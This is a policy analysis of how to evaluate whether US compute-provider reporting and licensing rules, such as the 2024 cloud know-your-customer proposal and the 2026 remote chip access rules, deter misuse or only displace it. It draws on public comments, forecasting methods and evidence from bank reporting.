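# Evaluating whether compute-provider reporting requirements deter or displace misuse

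## What compute providers may have to report, and what the rules are meant to prevent

Compute providers are firms that rent out computing power, from sellers of ordinary cloud servers to operators of large clusters of AI chips. Reporting requirements oblige them to tell a government about certain customers, transactions or uses. The United States proposed broad reporting rules in January 2024 but has not put them into force. In 2026 it adopted narrower rules on remote access to advanced chips, which go beyond reporting and require licences. No government or research group appears to have published an evaluation of either set of rules.

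Reporting rules are hard to evaluate partly because a provider can't tell from its own records whether closing an account stopped the misuse or moved it elsewhere. Suppose a provider discovers that a customer is using its servers to break into other people's networks, and closes the account. The customer may give up, or may resume the next day with another provider, under another name, or through a reseller, a firm that buys computing power from a provider and rents it to its own customers.

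Deterrence here means a fall in total misuse, across all providers and methods, because actors give up or do less. Displacement means misuse that continues after the rule at another provider, place or time, or by another method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers run 100 campaigns a month from rented servers, 80 at providers covered by a new rule and 20 elsewhere. A year later, they run 50 at covered providers and 35 elsewhere. Misuse at covered providers has fallen by 30 campaigns a month, but total misuse has fallen by only 15. If nothing else changed that year, half of the fall at covered providers was displacement.

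Misuse is harder to define because its meaning depends on the rule being evaluated. It is the use of rented computing power that the rule aims to prevent, and each evaluation has to specify what that use is. Lawful use that a government dislikes is not misuse, a distinction that is important for the chip rules of 2026.

Reporting requirements also differ from licence requirements, which make a transaction unlawful until the government approves it and so stop it at once, at least among firms that comply. Under a reporting requirement alone, a provider may keep serving the customer if it files its report on time. Reporting can therefore reduce misuse only indirectly, either because the customer does not want to be known or because officials act on what they learn.

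### The US proposal of January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, published the proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, on 29 January 2024. It concerns infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning rented servers, storage and networking on which customers run their own software. The preamble describes foreign hackers who rent US servers to steal data, spy and target critical infrastructure, and who then "can quickly move to replacement infrastructure" at other US providers. The Bureau therefore already saw displacement as part of the problem when it proposed the rules. Such actors are hard to track because they register only briefly, and when foreign resellers keep no identity records, investigators have none to obtain through the courts.

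The Bureau expected identity records to help law enforcement trace attackers and to help officials find victims and defend networks. The rule could provide these benefits even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

The rule text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), adds the purpose of keeping foreign persons from using US IaaS products for malicious cyber activity. Read literally, this purpose is met when an attacker moves from an American host to a European one, even though the victims are no better off. Evaluators therefore have to decide, before they look at any data, whether to measure misuse of US servers or the harm that occurs on any server. Under the definition of deterrence above, they have to measure the harm.

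The first duty is customer identification, often called "know your customer". Each US provider would have to keep a written programme for establishing whether a customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. A beneficial owner is anyone who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25 percent of it. If all of them are US persons, the rest of the rule does not apply to the account. If any are foreign, the provider must collect a set list of details and verify identity before opening the account, using documents, other methods or both. The programme must also set out what happens when verification fails, for example when the provider will refuse, restrict or close the account. The rule covers free trials and the cheapest virtual servers as well as large contracts.

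This would change how providers open accounts. Providers and others who commented on an earlier notice in 2021 told the Bureau that firms collected no uniform set of data when opening accounts, though most asked for an email address and a means of payment. Some commenters also expected malicious actors to get around identity checks.

The proposal would create several kinds of record, and only some of them reach the government.

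| Document | Who holds or receives it | Timing | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer record | The provider or its foreign reseller | Before the account opens; kept at least two years after closure or last access | Name, address, places of use, beneficial owners, payment details, email, telephone, IP addresses with times of access, method and result of verification |
| Programme certification | Commerce Department | At the start, then yearly | Methods of verifying customers and detecting abuse, number of customers, list of foreign resellers, number of foreign accounts still unverified and the plan for each |
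| Training report | Commerce Department | Within 15 days of the transaction, or of the provider's learning of it | Identity, payment and IP details of the foreign customer; estimated number of operations; start and end dates; type of AI chip; protection of the trained model; serious security breaches in the past four years |
| Foreign reseller's training report | The US provider, which forwards it to the Commerce Department | 15 days to reach the provider, 30 days to reach the Department | The same as the provider's own training report |

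For ordinary servers, the proposal mainly requires providers to keep records. A provider doesn't have to disclose the identity of a foreign customer renting a small server unless investigators ask for it, but it must send the Commerce Department an annual certification describing its procedures. The certification must include how the provider will stop foreign persons who failed verification from opening new accounts, which bears directly on displacement. This duty covers re-registration at the same provider. The proposal allows providers to share threat information but doesn't require them to tell each other whom they have turned away.

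An attacker could avoid identification by buying from a foreign reseller, so the US provider would have to ensure that each of its foreign resellers runs its own identification programme. The provider would also have to collect each reseller's yearly certification and give the Department the reseller's written programme within ten days of a request. If the provider knows that a reseller has not fixed a failing, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. Because these rules apply to foreign firms only through their US supplier, they would not cover a foreign host that owns its own servers and buys nothing from a US provider.

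The reports on AI training are the part of the rules closest to a reporting requirement in the strict sense. A provider would file one when it has "knowledge" of a transaction that could result in a foreign person training a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. In export-control law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a firm's deliberate avoidance of the facts. In one of the Bureau's examples, a US company that invests in a foreign one partly by giving it computing credits would have to report if it has reason to believe the credits will pay for such a model. In another, a company would have to report if, while training a model for a foreign client, it finds that adjustments have brought the model within the definition.

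The text leaves the exact definition of which models count to later interpretive rules. It refers to models with at least tens of billions of parameters and serious potential for harm, or with other "technical parameters of concern". The presidential order behind this part had set a temporary threshold of a training run of more than 10^26 operations on a very large cluster in one place.

Besides identification and reporting requirements, the proposal contains two special measures that would restrict accounts. The Secretary of Commerce could prohibit or set conditions on accounts held by foreign persons in a particular country if a significant number of people there were supplying or obtaining US IaaS products for malicious use. The Secretary could also do so for a named foreign person with a pattern of such conduct. Each measure would lapse after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it.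 Providers would not have to act on a measure until 180 days after the written determination, so a target who learned of the determination would have about six months to move.

Finally, a provider could earn an exemption from the identification and certification duties by running an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program. The provider would list "red flags", such as suspicious identity documents or odd account activity, watch for them, and respond by monitoring, suspending or closing accounts. The Secretary would also consider whether the provider cooperates with law enforcement and takes part in a data-sharing consortium. Exempt providers would still have to file the training reports. The exemption complicates evaluation because the providers most likely to apply are already good at catching abuse, so a simple comparison of exempt and non-exempt providers would attribute to the exemption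 a difference that existed before it.

A provider that failed to file reports or keep a programme would face a civil penalty of up to $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations could bring fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

### Legal basis and present status

The proposal rests on two executive orders, only one of which is still in force. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump issued on 19 January 2021, directed the Commerce Department to propose rules on verifying foreign customers. The exemption and the special measures also come from this order. Executive Order 14110, a wide-ranging order on AI that President Biden issued on 30 October 2023, added the training reports and the requirement that foreign resellers verify their customers. Both orders draw on the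 International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate foreign transactions during a declared emergency.

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025 but left the 2021 order in place. The identification requirements and special measures therefore kept their legal basis, while the training reports lost the instruction on which the Bureau had based them. The legal basis for the reseller duties is less clear. The 2021 order already called for procedures to verify foreign sub-lessees of US services, which might support some of those duties, but the explicit mandate was in the 2023 order. A government that wanted all these requirements today would probably need a new order or a statute for the training reports.

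AGORA, a tracker of AI laws and policies, lists the proposal as not enacted, based on a copy collected in March 2025, and no final rule seems to have followed. The proposal therefore has no effects to estimate yet, but evaluators can use its detailed design to plan a study and can measure misuse before any rule applies.

### The licensing rules of 2026

While the 2024 proposal stalled, the Bureau of Industry and Security addressed remote computing through chip export rules. In January 2026 it published *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule on how it reviews applications to export certain advanced chips. Applicants have to list certain remote users, meaning customers who would use the exported chips over a network. Because this reporting is part of the licensing process, officials receive the information before the chips ship and can refuse the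 licence because of it.

The second rule, in force since 19 November 2026, goes further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone exporting, re-exporting or transferring advanced chips to get a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre supplying a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Bureau decides on applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays. As an interim final rule, it took effect before the public had commented on it.

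The threshold for a significant volume is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000, summed over chips. TPP is the US export-control measure of a chip's computing power, roughly its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. With 16-bit numbers, the threshold is 750,000 trillion operations per second, the rated peak of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. A cluster running constantly at that peak would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the stopgap threshold in the 2023 order. The November rule therefore applies to much smaller amounts of computing than the training reports would probably have covered.

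*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes two features that matter for displacement. First, the threshold applies across "linked data centres", which are sites networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. This rules out the simplest form of structuring, splitting activity into parts that each stay below a threshold, but only where the sites are linked. Second, the duty still applies to the chips after export. If a data centre abroad starts with permitted customers and later begins to supply a Chinese company above the threshold, that change requires a licence. Data centres that were already supplying such customers have 90 days to obtain one.

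The same rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau considers the risk of diversion high. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports certain information. A rise in reports could therefore simply mean that more trade is using the exemption. The Bureau also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it mentions import restrictions and new licence requirements as possible responses.

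The rule does not cover chips that stay in American data centres, because export controls apply when chips leave the United States or change hands or use abroad. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reported that the Commerce Department has allowed Chinese companies to use Nvidia hardware in such data centres under both the present administration and the previous one. A Chinese customer who loses a contract in Malaysia might therefore look for one in the United States. Under the 2024 proposal, that customer would have had to show identification and, for a large enough training run, would have appeared in a report. Because the proposal is unfinished and the November rule is in force, such customers now face stricter treatment abroad than in the United States.

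Two bills in Congress concern the same gap. The Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Gottheimer presented it as giving companies legal clarity. Voluntary reports are harder for evaluators to interpret than mandatory ones, because their number depends more on how willing providers are to report, as well as on how much misuse there is. The Remote Access Security Act would write remote access into the export-control statute itself. It passed the House in January 2026 but does not appear to have become law. The November rule does not depend on it, because the Bureau amended its existing regulations.

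### Three aims that need separate evaluations

The measures serve at least three aims, though public debate tends to treat them as one policy of knowing who uses the cloud. Evidence about one aim supports few conclusions about the others.

The 2021 order and the identification duties are meant to stop cyberattacks run from rented servers. The 2024 text provides a workable definition of misuse here: unauthorised activity that seeks to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems or the information on them. Attackers may need only a few cheap servers, which hosts all over the world can supply, and they can also use hacked machines instead of renting. Because they can move easily, displacement is a serious possibility, and a count of closed accounts at US providers is nearly useless by itself. An evaluation should measure attacks, wherever they come from.

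The training reports had another purpose, to let the government learn which foreign customers were training powerful models. Training such a model was not an offence under the proposal, so appearing in a report did not imply wrongdoing. The reports would succeed if officials received accurate, timely information about most of the relevant training runs. A fall in the number of reports might mean fewer runs, or it might mean that customers had moved to providers outside the rule, and the government would then know less than before. If a legitimate foreign laboratory left for a non-US provider to avoid the paperwork, that would count as a drawback of the rule rather than as deterrence.

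The 2026 rules aim to enforce chip controls. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The relevant users are companies that rent hundreds or thousands of chips under contract, so they are fewer and easier to see than hackers with stolen credit cards. Misuse would mean supplying these companies above the threshold without a licence. The companies might respond by staying below the threshold, renting at unlinked sites or in the United States, or using chips that US rules do not cover.

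In the text of the November chip rule, the Bureau argues that foreign rivals could use the computing power to train models for cyber-espionage and disruption, among other military and intelligence purposes. That may well be right, but someone would have to rent a cluster, train a model on it, and then use the model to carry out an operation. Because the link is so indirect, a rise or fall in cyberattacks in 2027 would be weak evidence of whether the chip rule had worked.

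Misuse is also hardest to define for chip controls, because renting chips remotely was generally treated as lawful until November 2026. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley Rein, the Bureau advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in a third country that it could not have imported without a licence. Supporters of the new rule call this a loophole. In the House committee on China's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), its chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the closing of gaps that "China has been exploiting for years". Exploiting a loophole is still lawful, and a count of misuse that included every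 such rental before November would fall steeply when the rule arrived, partly because the definition had changed.

The rule itself makes it harder to count the misuse that came before it. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data-centre deployments that gave remote access to companies from the listed countries. If those assertions are correct, some of the earlier rentals were already violations and belong in the pre-rule count; otherwise, that count is near zero. Until a court or the Bureau settles the question, it is best to put the disputed rentals in a separate category and calculate results with and without them.

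## Asking providers, investigators and critics what they expect

Consultation comes first because the people a rule affects hold most of the data about it. A government can work out little on its own, as the cost estimates for the 2024 proposal show. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the number of affected US firms between 25 and 1,837. The higher figure includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably rent out no servers. The Bureau could not estimate the number of foreign resellers, because only the providers know who they are.

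Providers, investigators and critics also predict the rule's effects. An evaluator who records these predictions before the rule starts can check them later. Without a record, each side can say afterwards that it expected whatever happened.

### The 2021 notice and the advisory committee

In September 2021 the Commerce Department, which includes the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave the public a month to comment on how it should carry out that year's executive order on foreign customers. Several of its questions would also suit an evaluation, including how providers detect fake names and forged documents, whether they could check foreign customers without in practice having to check everyone, and whether extra vetting could keep attackers from renting replacement servers.

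The notice drew 21 comments. Many commenters supported record-keeping, and most of those who discussed identity checks wanted them for all new customers. Some expected any such rule to fail because malicious actors know how to avoid identity checks. Others warned that the special measures, which would restrict accounts from particular countries or persons, would send foreign customers to companies based abroad.

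The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in the preamble to the 2024 proposal. It dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers, which it now thought too burdensome, and let each provider design checks to fit its own risks. It also agreed that foreign subsidiaries of US providers fall outside the rule. It offered no evidence either way on evasion. Two of these concessions could affect displacement. A false identity is presumably easier to pass off when nobody checks a national number, and a customer can now avoid the rule by moving to a foreign subsidiary of the same provider. Evaluators should therefore note which version of a rule each prediction was about.

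The White House asked the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), an industry panel, to study how foreign attackers abuse American servers and networks. NSTAC found in *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023) that identity checks on foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" such abuse. Experts had told it that the most capable attackers can already look American by using hacked US internet addresses, virtual private networks and US telephone numbers. A rule aimed only at foreigners would give them another reason to do so, increase demand for stolen identities, and lead some attackers to move to uncooperative hosts abroad, where American investigators cannot rely on domestic legal process.

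The committee also found that nobody had properly documented how common the abuse is. Officials could not say precisely which kinds of abuse worried them most, and one admitted having no data on whether identity checks would help. The committee's finding against the checks therefore rests on expert judgement, and the lack of data weakens that finding as much as it weakens the case for the rule. One company did testify from experience, saying that its business had suffered significantly in a country that imposed identity checks because customers did not want to hand over the extra information. An evaluator should ask that company for its figures.

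Some officials told the committee that identity checks would make the market more transparent and improve threat monitoring by standardising the data. The CyberWire's *NSTAC report offers guidance on combating abuse of domestic infrastructure* describes the simpler argument for deterrence, that cybercriminals don't want anyone to connect their names with their activities.

### The 2024 comments

The 2024 proposal was open for comment for three months, and most of the published objections begin by warning of evasion. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024) predicts that attackers would recruit Americans to open accounts for them, or invent American customers and sign up from a US internet address. The think tank also warns that the resulting records might create a false sense of security, and that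 sophisticated state actors would find the checks "a mere inconvenience". ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, from another Washington think tank, adds shell companies and the purchase of verified accounts in criminal markets. The trade association CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* points out that attackers don't need to rent anything, citing the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon, which had hidden its attacks behind hijacked routers and security cameras.

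Cost was the other main objection. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized hosting and domain-name firms, argued that providers can identify foreigners reliably only by checking everyone. It contrasted the government's estimate of 20 minutes and $39 per check with a survey in which banks reported spending $500 to $4,500. The comparison probably overstates the cost, since the bank reviews took 31 to 210 days and opening a small server account is much simpler. More usefully, one Coalition member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a programme. CCIA expected providers to take the money from security work and to withdraw free services that protect small websites from attack.

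CDT (2024), a comment from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, argued that the proposed reports on AI training would break the Stored Communications Act. That law generally requires the government to obtain a subpoena, court order or warrant before a cloud firm hands over customer details. If a court agreed with CDT and providers stopped filing, an evaluator might mistake the missing reports for a fall in training. CDT also warned that stored identity records would attract hackers, and that foreign customers might move to less secure providers.

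Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made the best case for the proposal. They called customer identification an important first step that could deter foreign attackers from using US providers. But they accepted that it would not deter anyone from using a foreign provider with weaker checks, and urged the government to agree on similar rules with allies.

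Feldgoise and Dohmen were more sceptical of the training reports. Developers could go abroad or spread a training run across several providers so that none supplies enough computing to have to report it. Attackers could also skip training and use an existing open model, as criminals had already done with Meta's Llama 2. Even complete reporting of training runs would therefore miss some of the activity that worries the government. Feldgoise and Dohmen wanted the reports to wait until allies had adopted matching rules. BSA, a trade association for software companies, was more favourable. It thought "know your customer" rules could help governments see who is training the most capable models, if the rules were narrow enough.

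US agencies normally answer comments when they issue a final rule. The Bureau has not issued one, so the 2024 comments have had no formal reply.

### Predictions that data could confirm or refute

Few of these claims are precise enough to test as written. For example, a prediction that a rule is "unlikely to decrease" abuse doesn't specify the period, the basis for comparison, or how large a decrease would count. The table restates the main predictions with the data relevant to each. All comparisons are with the period before the rule.

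| Prediction | Data that would support it | Data that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign attackers pose as US customers | Among accounts closed for abuse, a rising share opened as American under false or borrowed names | A stable share, although providers investigate as thoroughly as before |
| The trade in stolen identities and verified accounts grows | More US cloud accounts for sale in criminal markets, relative to other kinds of account | No relative change, or fewer accounts at higher prices |
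| Misuse moves to foreign hosts or hacked machines | Attacks from these sources rise as attacks from covered providers fall | Attacks from covered providers fall and no other source rises |
| Lawful foreign customers leave | US providers lose foreign customers to rivals abroad, and those leaving give identity checks as the reason | US providers and foreign rivals keep their shares of the market |
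| Investigations become faster | Less time between a legal request and a named suspect; more requests that lead to a real person | Records arrive quickly but mostly lead to stolen identities |
| State-backed attackers are little affected | Attacks by criminals fall while attacks by state-backed groups do not | Both fall, or state-backed groups switch to costlier methods |
| Compliance draws resources away from security | Providers move staff out of their abuse teams and take longer to detect abuse | Abuse teams keep their staff and their speed |
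| AI developers split or move training runs | Many jobs just below the reporting threshold; related customers training at several providers | No cluster of jobs below the threshold and few related customers |

Critics often predict that attackers will both use false identities and switch to foreign providers, but an attacker who can easily pass as an American has little reason to switch. If most attackers stay under false names, the checks are weak. If most leave, the checks work at US providers, but the harm may continue from elsewhere.

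The price of verified accounts on criminal markets should also be interpreted alongside the number for sale. If prices rise and fewer accounts are for sale, the checks have probably made accounts harder to obtain, which raises attackers' costs and may deter some of them. If prices rise and more accounts are for sale, demand has more likely grown, as NSTAC expected.

### Weighing what people submit

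Providers know how abusive customers sign up, how often they return and what checks cost. They would also pay for the checks, so their accounts of attackers' methods deserve more trust than their cost estimates. Investigators know how often an identity record leads to a person, but they would gain records without paying for them. Other supporters also have interests. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, the Motion Picture Association wanted a definition of covered services broad enough to include online advertising and payment processing. Film studios that pursue pirate websites would presumably find such records useful.

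Agreement among commenters is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them work together. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, which filed its own comment, also signed a joint letter published by CCIA (2024). So did the Cyber Threat Alliance, which partnered with the Institute for Security and Technology on a study of alternatives. Executives from Amazon and Broadcom led the NSTAC study, and its members included staff of Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Industry groups then cited the committee's findings against the rule, as did the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which wanted the 2021 order revised or rescinded. An evaluator should treat these comments and studies as one well-informed industry view.

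Statements against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. Examples include the official's admission of having no data and the partial support from BSA, some of whose members sell cloud services.

The dockets also leave out people whose evidence would help:

- **Small providers** seldom write for themselves. They may also know less about abuse on their own servers, because, as NSTAC heard, some avoid looking for it in case a discovery makes them liable.
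- **Attack victims** can say whether attacks have become rarer or only come from different addresses. Evaluators could reach them through insurers and the firms that clean up after breaches.
- **Foreign regulators** may be the first to learn that attackers have moved to hosts in their countries.
- **Ordinary foreign customers** bear much of the inconvenience and rarely follow US rulemaking. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* warns of harm to civil society groups and marginalised people abroad, some of whom may fear that identity records will reach their own governments. A short anonymous survey in their own languages would reach more of them than a notice in the Federal Register.

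### Confidential evidence and recorded forecasts

Providers are unlikely to publish how many abusive accounts they miss. The 2021 notice let them mark business information as confidential if they also supplied a public summary detailed enough for others to understand the substance. An evaluation could use the same arrangement, with a common form so that every provider counts closed accounts and repeat offenders the same way. Evaluators should give less weight to confidential claims that they can't check against records, because critics can't challenge those claims. Evaluators should also decide in advance whether enforcement officials may see the submissions, because providers that fear penalties will report less.

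Expert forecasts can fill some of the gaps if each question will have an indisputable answer. For example, the organiser might ask whether, a year after the rule takes effect, at least half of the accounts that covered providers close for abuse will be registered in the United States. Experts first answer alone, so that senior participants don't sway the rest. They then read one another's anonymous reasons and revise their answers, and the organiser publishes the median and the spread.

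Suppose a provider's fraud analyst gives this outcome a probability of 80 percent and an investigator gives it 30 percent. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, the analyst scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and the investigator scores (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. One question is little evidence of anyone's judgement, but a few dozen would start to show whose expectations deserve weight when the government revises the rule.

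Experts should also forecast the level of misuse with and without the rule. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an expert expects 120 attack campaigns a month without the rule and 100 with it. If the count a year later is 110, the expert was wrong about the level but may still have been right that the rule would prevent 20 campaigns a month. Checking that requires an estimate of how many campaigns there would have been without the rule.

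Organisers should collect and date the forecasts before customers begin to react, which may be well before the rule applies. There is still time to do this for the 2024 proposal. Forecasts about the November 2026 chip rule would still precede part of its effect if they were made during the 90 days that existing suppliers have to obtain a licence.

When evaluators publish their design, they should list the main claims they received and what they did about each one. For example, if a hosting firm says that banned customers return within hours, and the evaluators therefore count new accounts daily instead of monthly, the list should record that change. It should also explain why they rejected other suggestions. Contributors can then see whether their evidence had any effect, and outsiders can see whether the evaluators listened mainly to the largest firms.

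### A provider consortium as a rival policy

Many critics of identity checks wanted providers to focus on detecting abuse instead. SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, preferred the abuse-deterrence programmes that could earn providers an exemption under the 2024 proposal. *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* (Kelly and Saade, 2025), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a possible design for the data-sharing consortium that the proposal encouraged.

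Their starting point is that risk changes over the life of an account, while identity checks happen mainly at sign-up. One provider told them that attackers now spread their work over several clouds, so a firm may see suspicious activity on a rival's platform and be unable to act on it. The consortium would begin with US providers of all sizes sharing warning signs and good practice, then test shared technology, and finally link members' detection systems. Reputable foreign providers and security companies could join later. Government agencies would exchange tips with the consortium but would not be standing members, partly because customers might see the consortium as a surveillance programme.

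Kelly and Saade recommend federated learning for the shared technology. Each provider trains a copy of a common detection model on its own customer data and sends only the updated model settings to a central server. The server combines the updates and returns an improved model to all the providers. This lets providers learn from abuse on one another's platforms without exchanging customer records.

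Identity checks should mainly reduce the number of abusive accounts that open. A consortium should shorten the time that abusive accounts stay open, and make it harder for a customer banned by one member to start again at another. Neither policy does much to stop attackers who move to a host outside the scheme. A fair comparison would therefore use the same measure of total misuse for both policies, count the costs to providers and lawful customers, and include a group of providers that adopt both.

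The consortium needs such a test as much as the identity checks do. Kelly and Saade drew on a working group made up mostly of providers, and Microsoft paid for part of the project. Critics faulted the government for proposing identity checks without evidence that they work, but the case for a consortium also rests largely on providers' own experience. Members that compare warning signs could notice when an attacker moves from one of them to another, which would help an evaluator. But the government would have to make independent evaluators' access to that information a condition of any exemption, since the providers would otherwise control the evidence about their own scheme.

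## Choosing measures of success

Banks in the United States have had to report large cash transactions since 1972. The Government Accountability Office's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury bureau that collects these reports, still had no performance goals specific to them, and recommended reducing the number that go unused. The American Bar Foundation's *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (2014), a study of how assessors judge countries' anti-money-laundering rules, says that nobody can assess such a regime without explicit objectives. A government that regulates compute providers can avoid this problem by choosing its measures of success before the rule takes effect.

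### The steps from rule to result

A reporting requirement reduces harm through a series of steps. Providers comply, officials learn something new from their reports and act on it, misuse becomes harder, total misuse falls, and victims suffer less harm. The table lists measures for each step and signs that the step has failed.

| Step | Measures | Signs of a break |
|---|---|---|
| Providers comply | Share of required checks and reports that providers complete correctly and on time | Many accounts have no verified owner |
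| Reports carry new information | Share of reports that name a customer or activity unknown to officials; share that lead to a real person | Reports repeat what officials know, or lead to stolen identities |
| Officials act | Share of reports that officials open; time from a report to an inquiry or a closed account | Reports pile up unread |
| Misuse becomes costlier | Price of a verified account in criminal markets; time attackers need to replace a closed account | Attackers return within hours at the same price |
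| Total misuse falls | Attack campaigns a month, from all providers and methods | Attacks from covered providers fall and attacks from elsewhere rise by as much |
| Harm falls | Victims' losses; days of disrupted service | Attackers run fewer campaigns but do more damage with each |

The steps in a reporting requirement don't always depend on one another. An attacker who fears identification may give up before any official has read a report. If misuse falls while reports go unread, the identity checks probably caused the decline, and the government could stop requiring the reports.

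British fraud figures illustrate why a measure of one step can't stand in for a measure of another. The Home Office's *Economic Crime Plan 2* (2025), a progress report on the government's plan against economic crime, reports a 54 percent rise in police "disruptions" of fraud in the year to March 2024. A national crime survey estimated that fraud offences rose 31 percent in the year to March 2025, while the finance industry's recorded losses barely changed in 2024. The sources and periods differ, so these figures don't prove that the disruptions failed. But the government could have appeared to be winning or losing badly, depending on whether it published only the disruptions or only the offences.

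The Home Office concludes that it can't yet robustly assess overall progress. It relies on indirect measures in several areas, its data arrive late, and it often can't say what a good result would be. Even a major discovery can be ambiguous. After Singapore announced a multi-billion-dollar money-laundering case in August 2023, IFC Review's *What Does Success Look Like In The Fight Against Financial Crime?* asked whether the controls had succeeded by finding the scheme or failed by not preventing it.

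### Why the number of reports is a poor measure

Reports are easy to count, but their number can rise while their value falls. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models this problem in money laundering enforcement. In the model, banks monitor transactions and the government uses their reports to decide whom to investigate. It fines banks that fail to report money laundering. If the fines are excessive, banks protect themselves by also reporting less suspicious transactions, which makes the reports less informative.

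In a simplified model, a compute provider pays *c* to file a report and a fine of *F* if it fails to report a customer who turns out to be malicious. If the customer has a probability *p* of being malicious, filing is worthwhile when *pF* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*F*. If, to use invented numbers, a report costs $100 and the fine is $10,000, the provider reports every customer with more than a 1 percent chance of being malicious. Raising the fine to $1 million lowers that threshold to 0.01 percent.

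Suppose the lower fine produces 1,000 reports, 100 of them about malicious customers, and the higher fine produces 20,000 reports, 150 about malicious customers. Investigators have time to investigate 500 and can't tell which are most promising. On average, they find 50 malicious customers under the lower fine and about four under the higher one. A government that judged the rule by the number of reports would conclude that the higher fine had made it 20 times more successful.

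Banks don't always respond this way. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks' reports before and after inspections, using other banks to allow for general trends. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is compatible with Takáts's model, which concerns excessive penalties, because the Italian banks may have been reporting too little.

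New kinds of reporters may file less useful reports than banks do. The Egmont Group (2026), a network of the national agencies that receive financial reports, found that defensive or poor reports reduce the intelligence these agencies can produce, particularly when the reports come from outside the financial sector. Compute providers filing their first reports would probably resemble non-financial firms more than banks.

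#### How many bank reports do investigators use?

US financial firms filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). FinCEN doesn't say what share of them led to an investigation. The best recent evidence comes from the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency. Its criminal investigators searched the bank filings in 94 percent of their cases that year, but only 11.7 percent of their investigations began with a filing (IRS 2026).

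In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (2026), Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, draws a harsh conclusion from these figures. The 28.7 million reports include every kind of filing, and 21.5 million of them are routine reports of large cash transactions. The 275 investigations are an estimate for one agency, which appears to count only those started by suspicious-activity reports. Including other filings would raise the estimate to about 308. Since 464 agencies can search the database, the comparison understates how much investigators use it. Anthony is still right that helping an investigation and starting one are different benefits.

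FinCEN's favourable figures have gaps too. Tax investigators won convictions in 98 percent of the cases in which the main subject had a filing, but FinCEN gives no rate for cases without one. About 90 percent of the users who answered its survey called the data valuable, but FinCEN warns that the response rate was low. Users also don't pay for the reports. More broadly, GAO (2024) found in a separate review that the government doesn't collect comprehensive data on financial crime across its agencies.

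Banks must file a cash report on any customer who moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, and the share of reports that law enforcement opens is a direct measure of their use. Between 2014 and 2023, law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's search portal to open about 5.4 percent of the reports filed in that period. Nobody knows in advance which reports an investigator will need, so a low share doesn't make them useless, and nearly all the agencies that GAO surveyed considered them important. But GAO concluded that FinCEN could collect far fewer without making them less useful. If the threshold had risen with inflation since 1972, banks would have filed at least 90 percent fewer reports each year since 2014. However, the IRS points out that in nearly half of the investigations it opened in 2025, the main subject had a cash report below $20,000.

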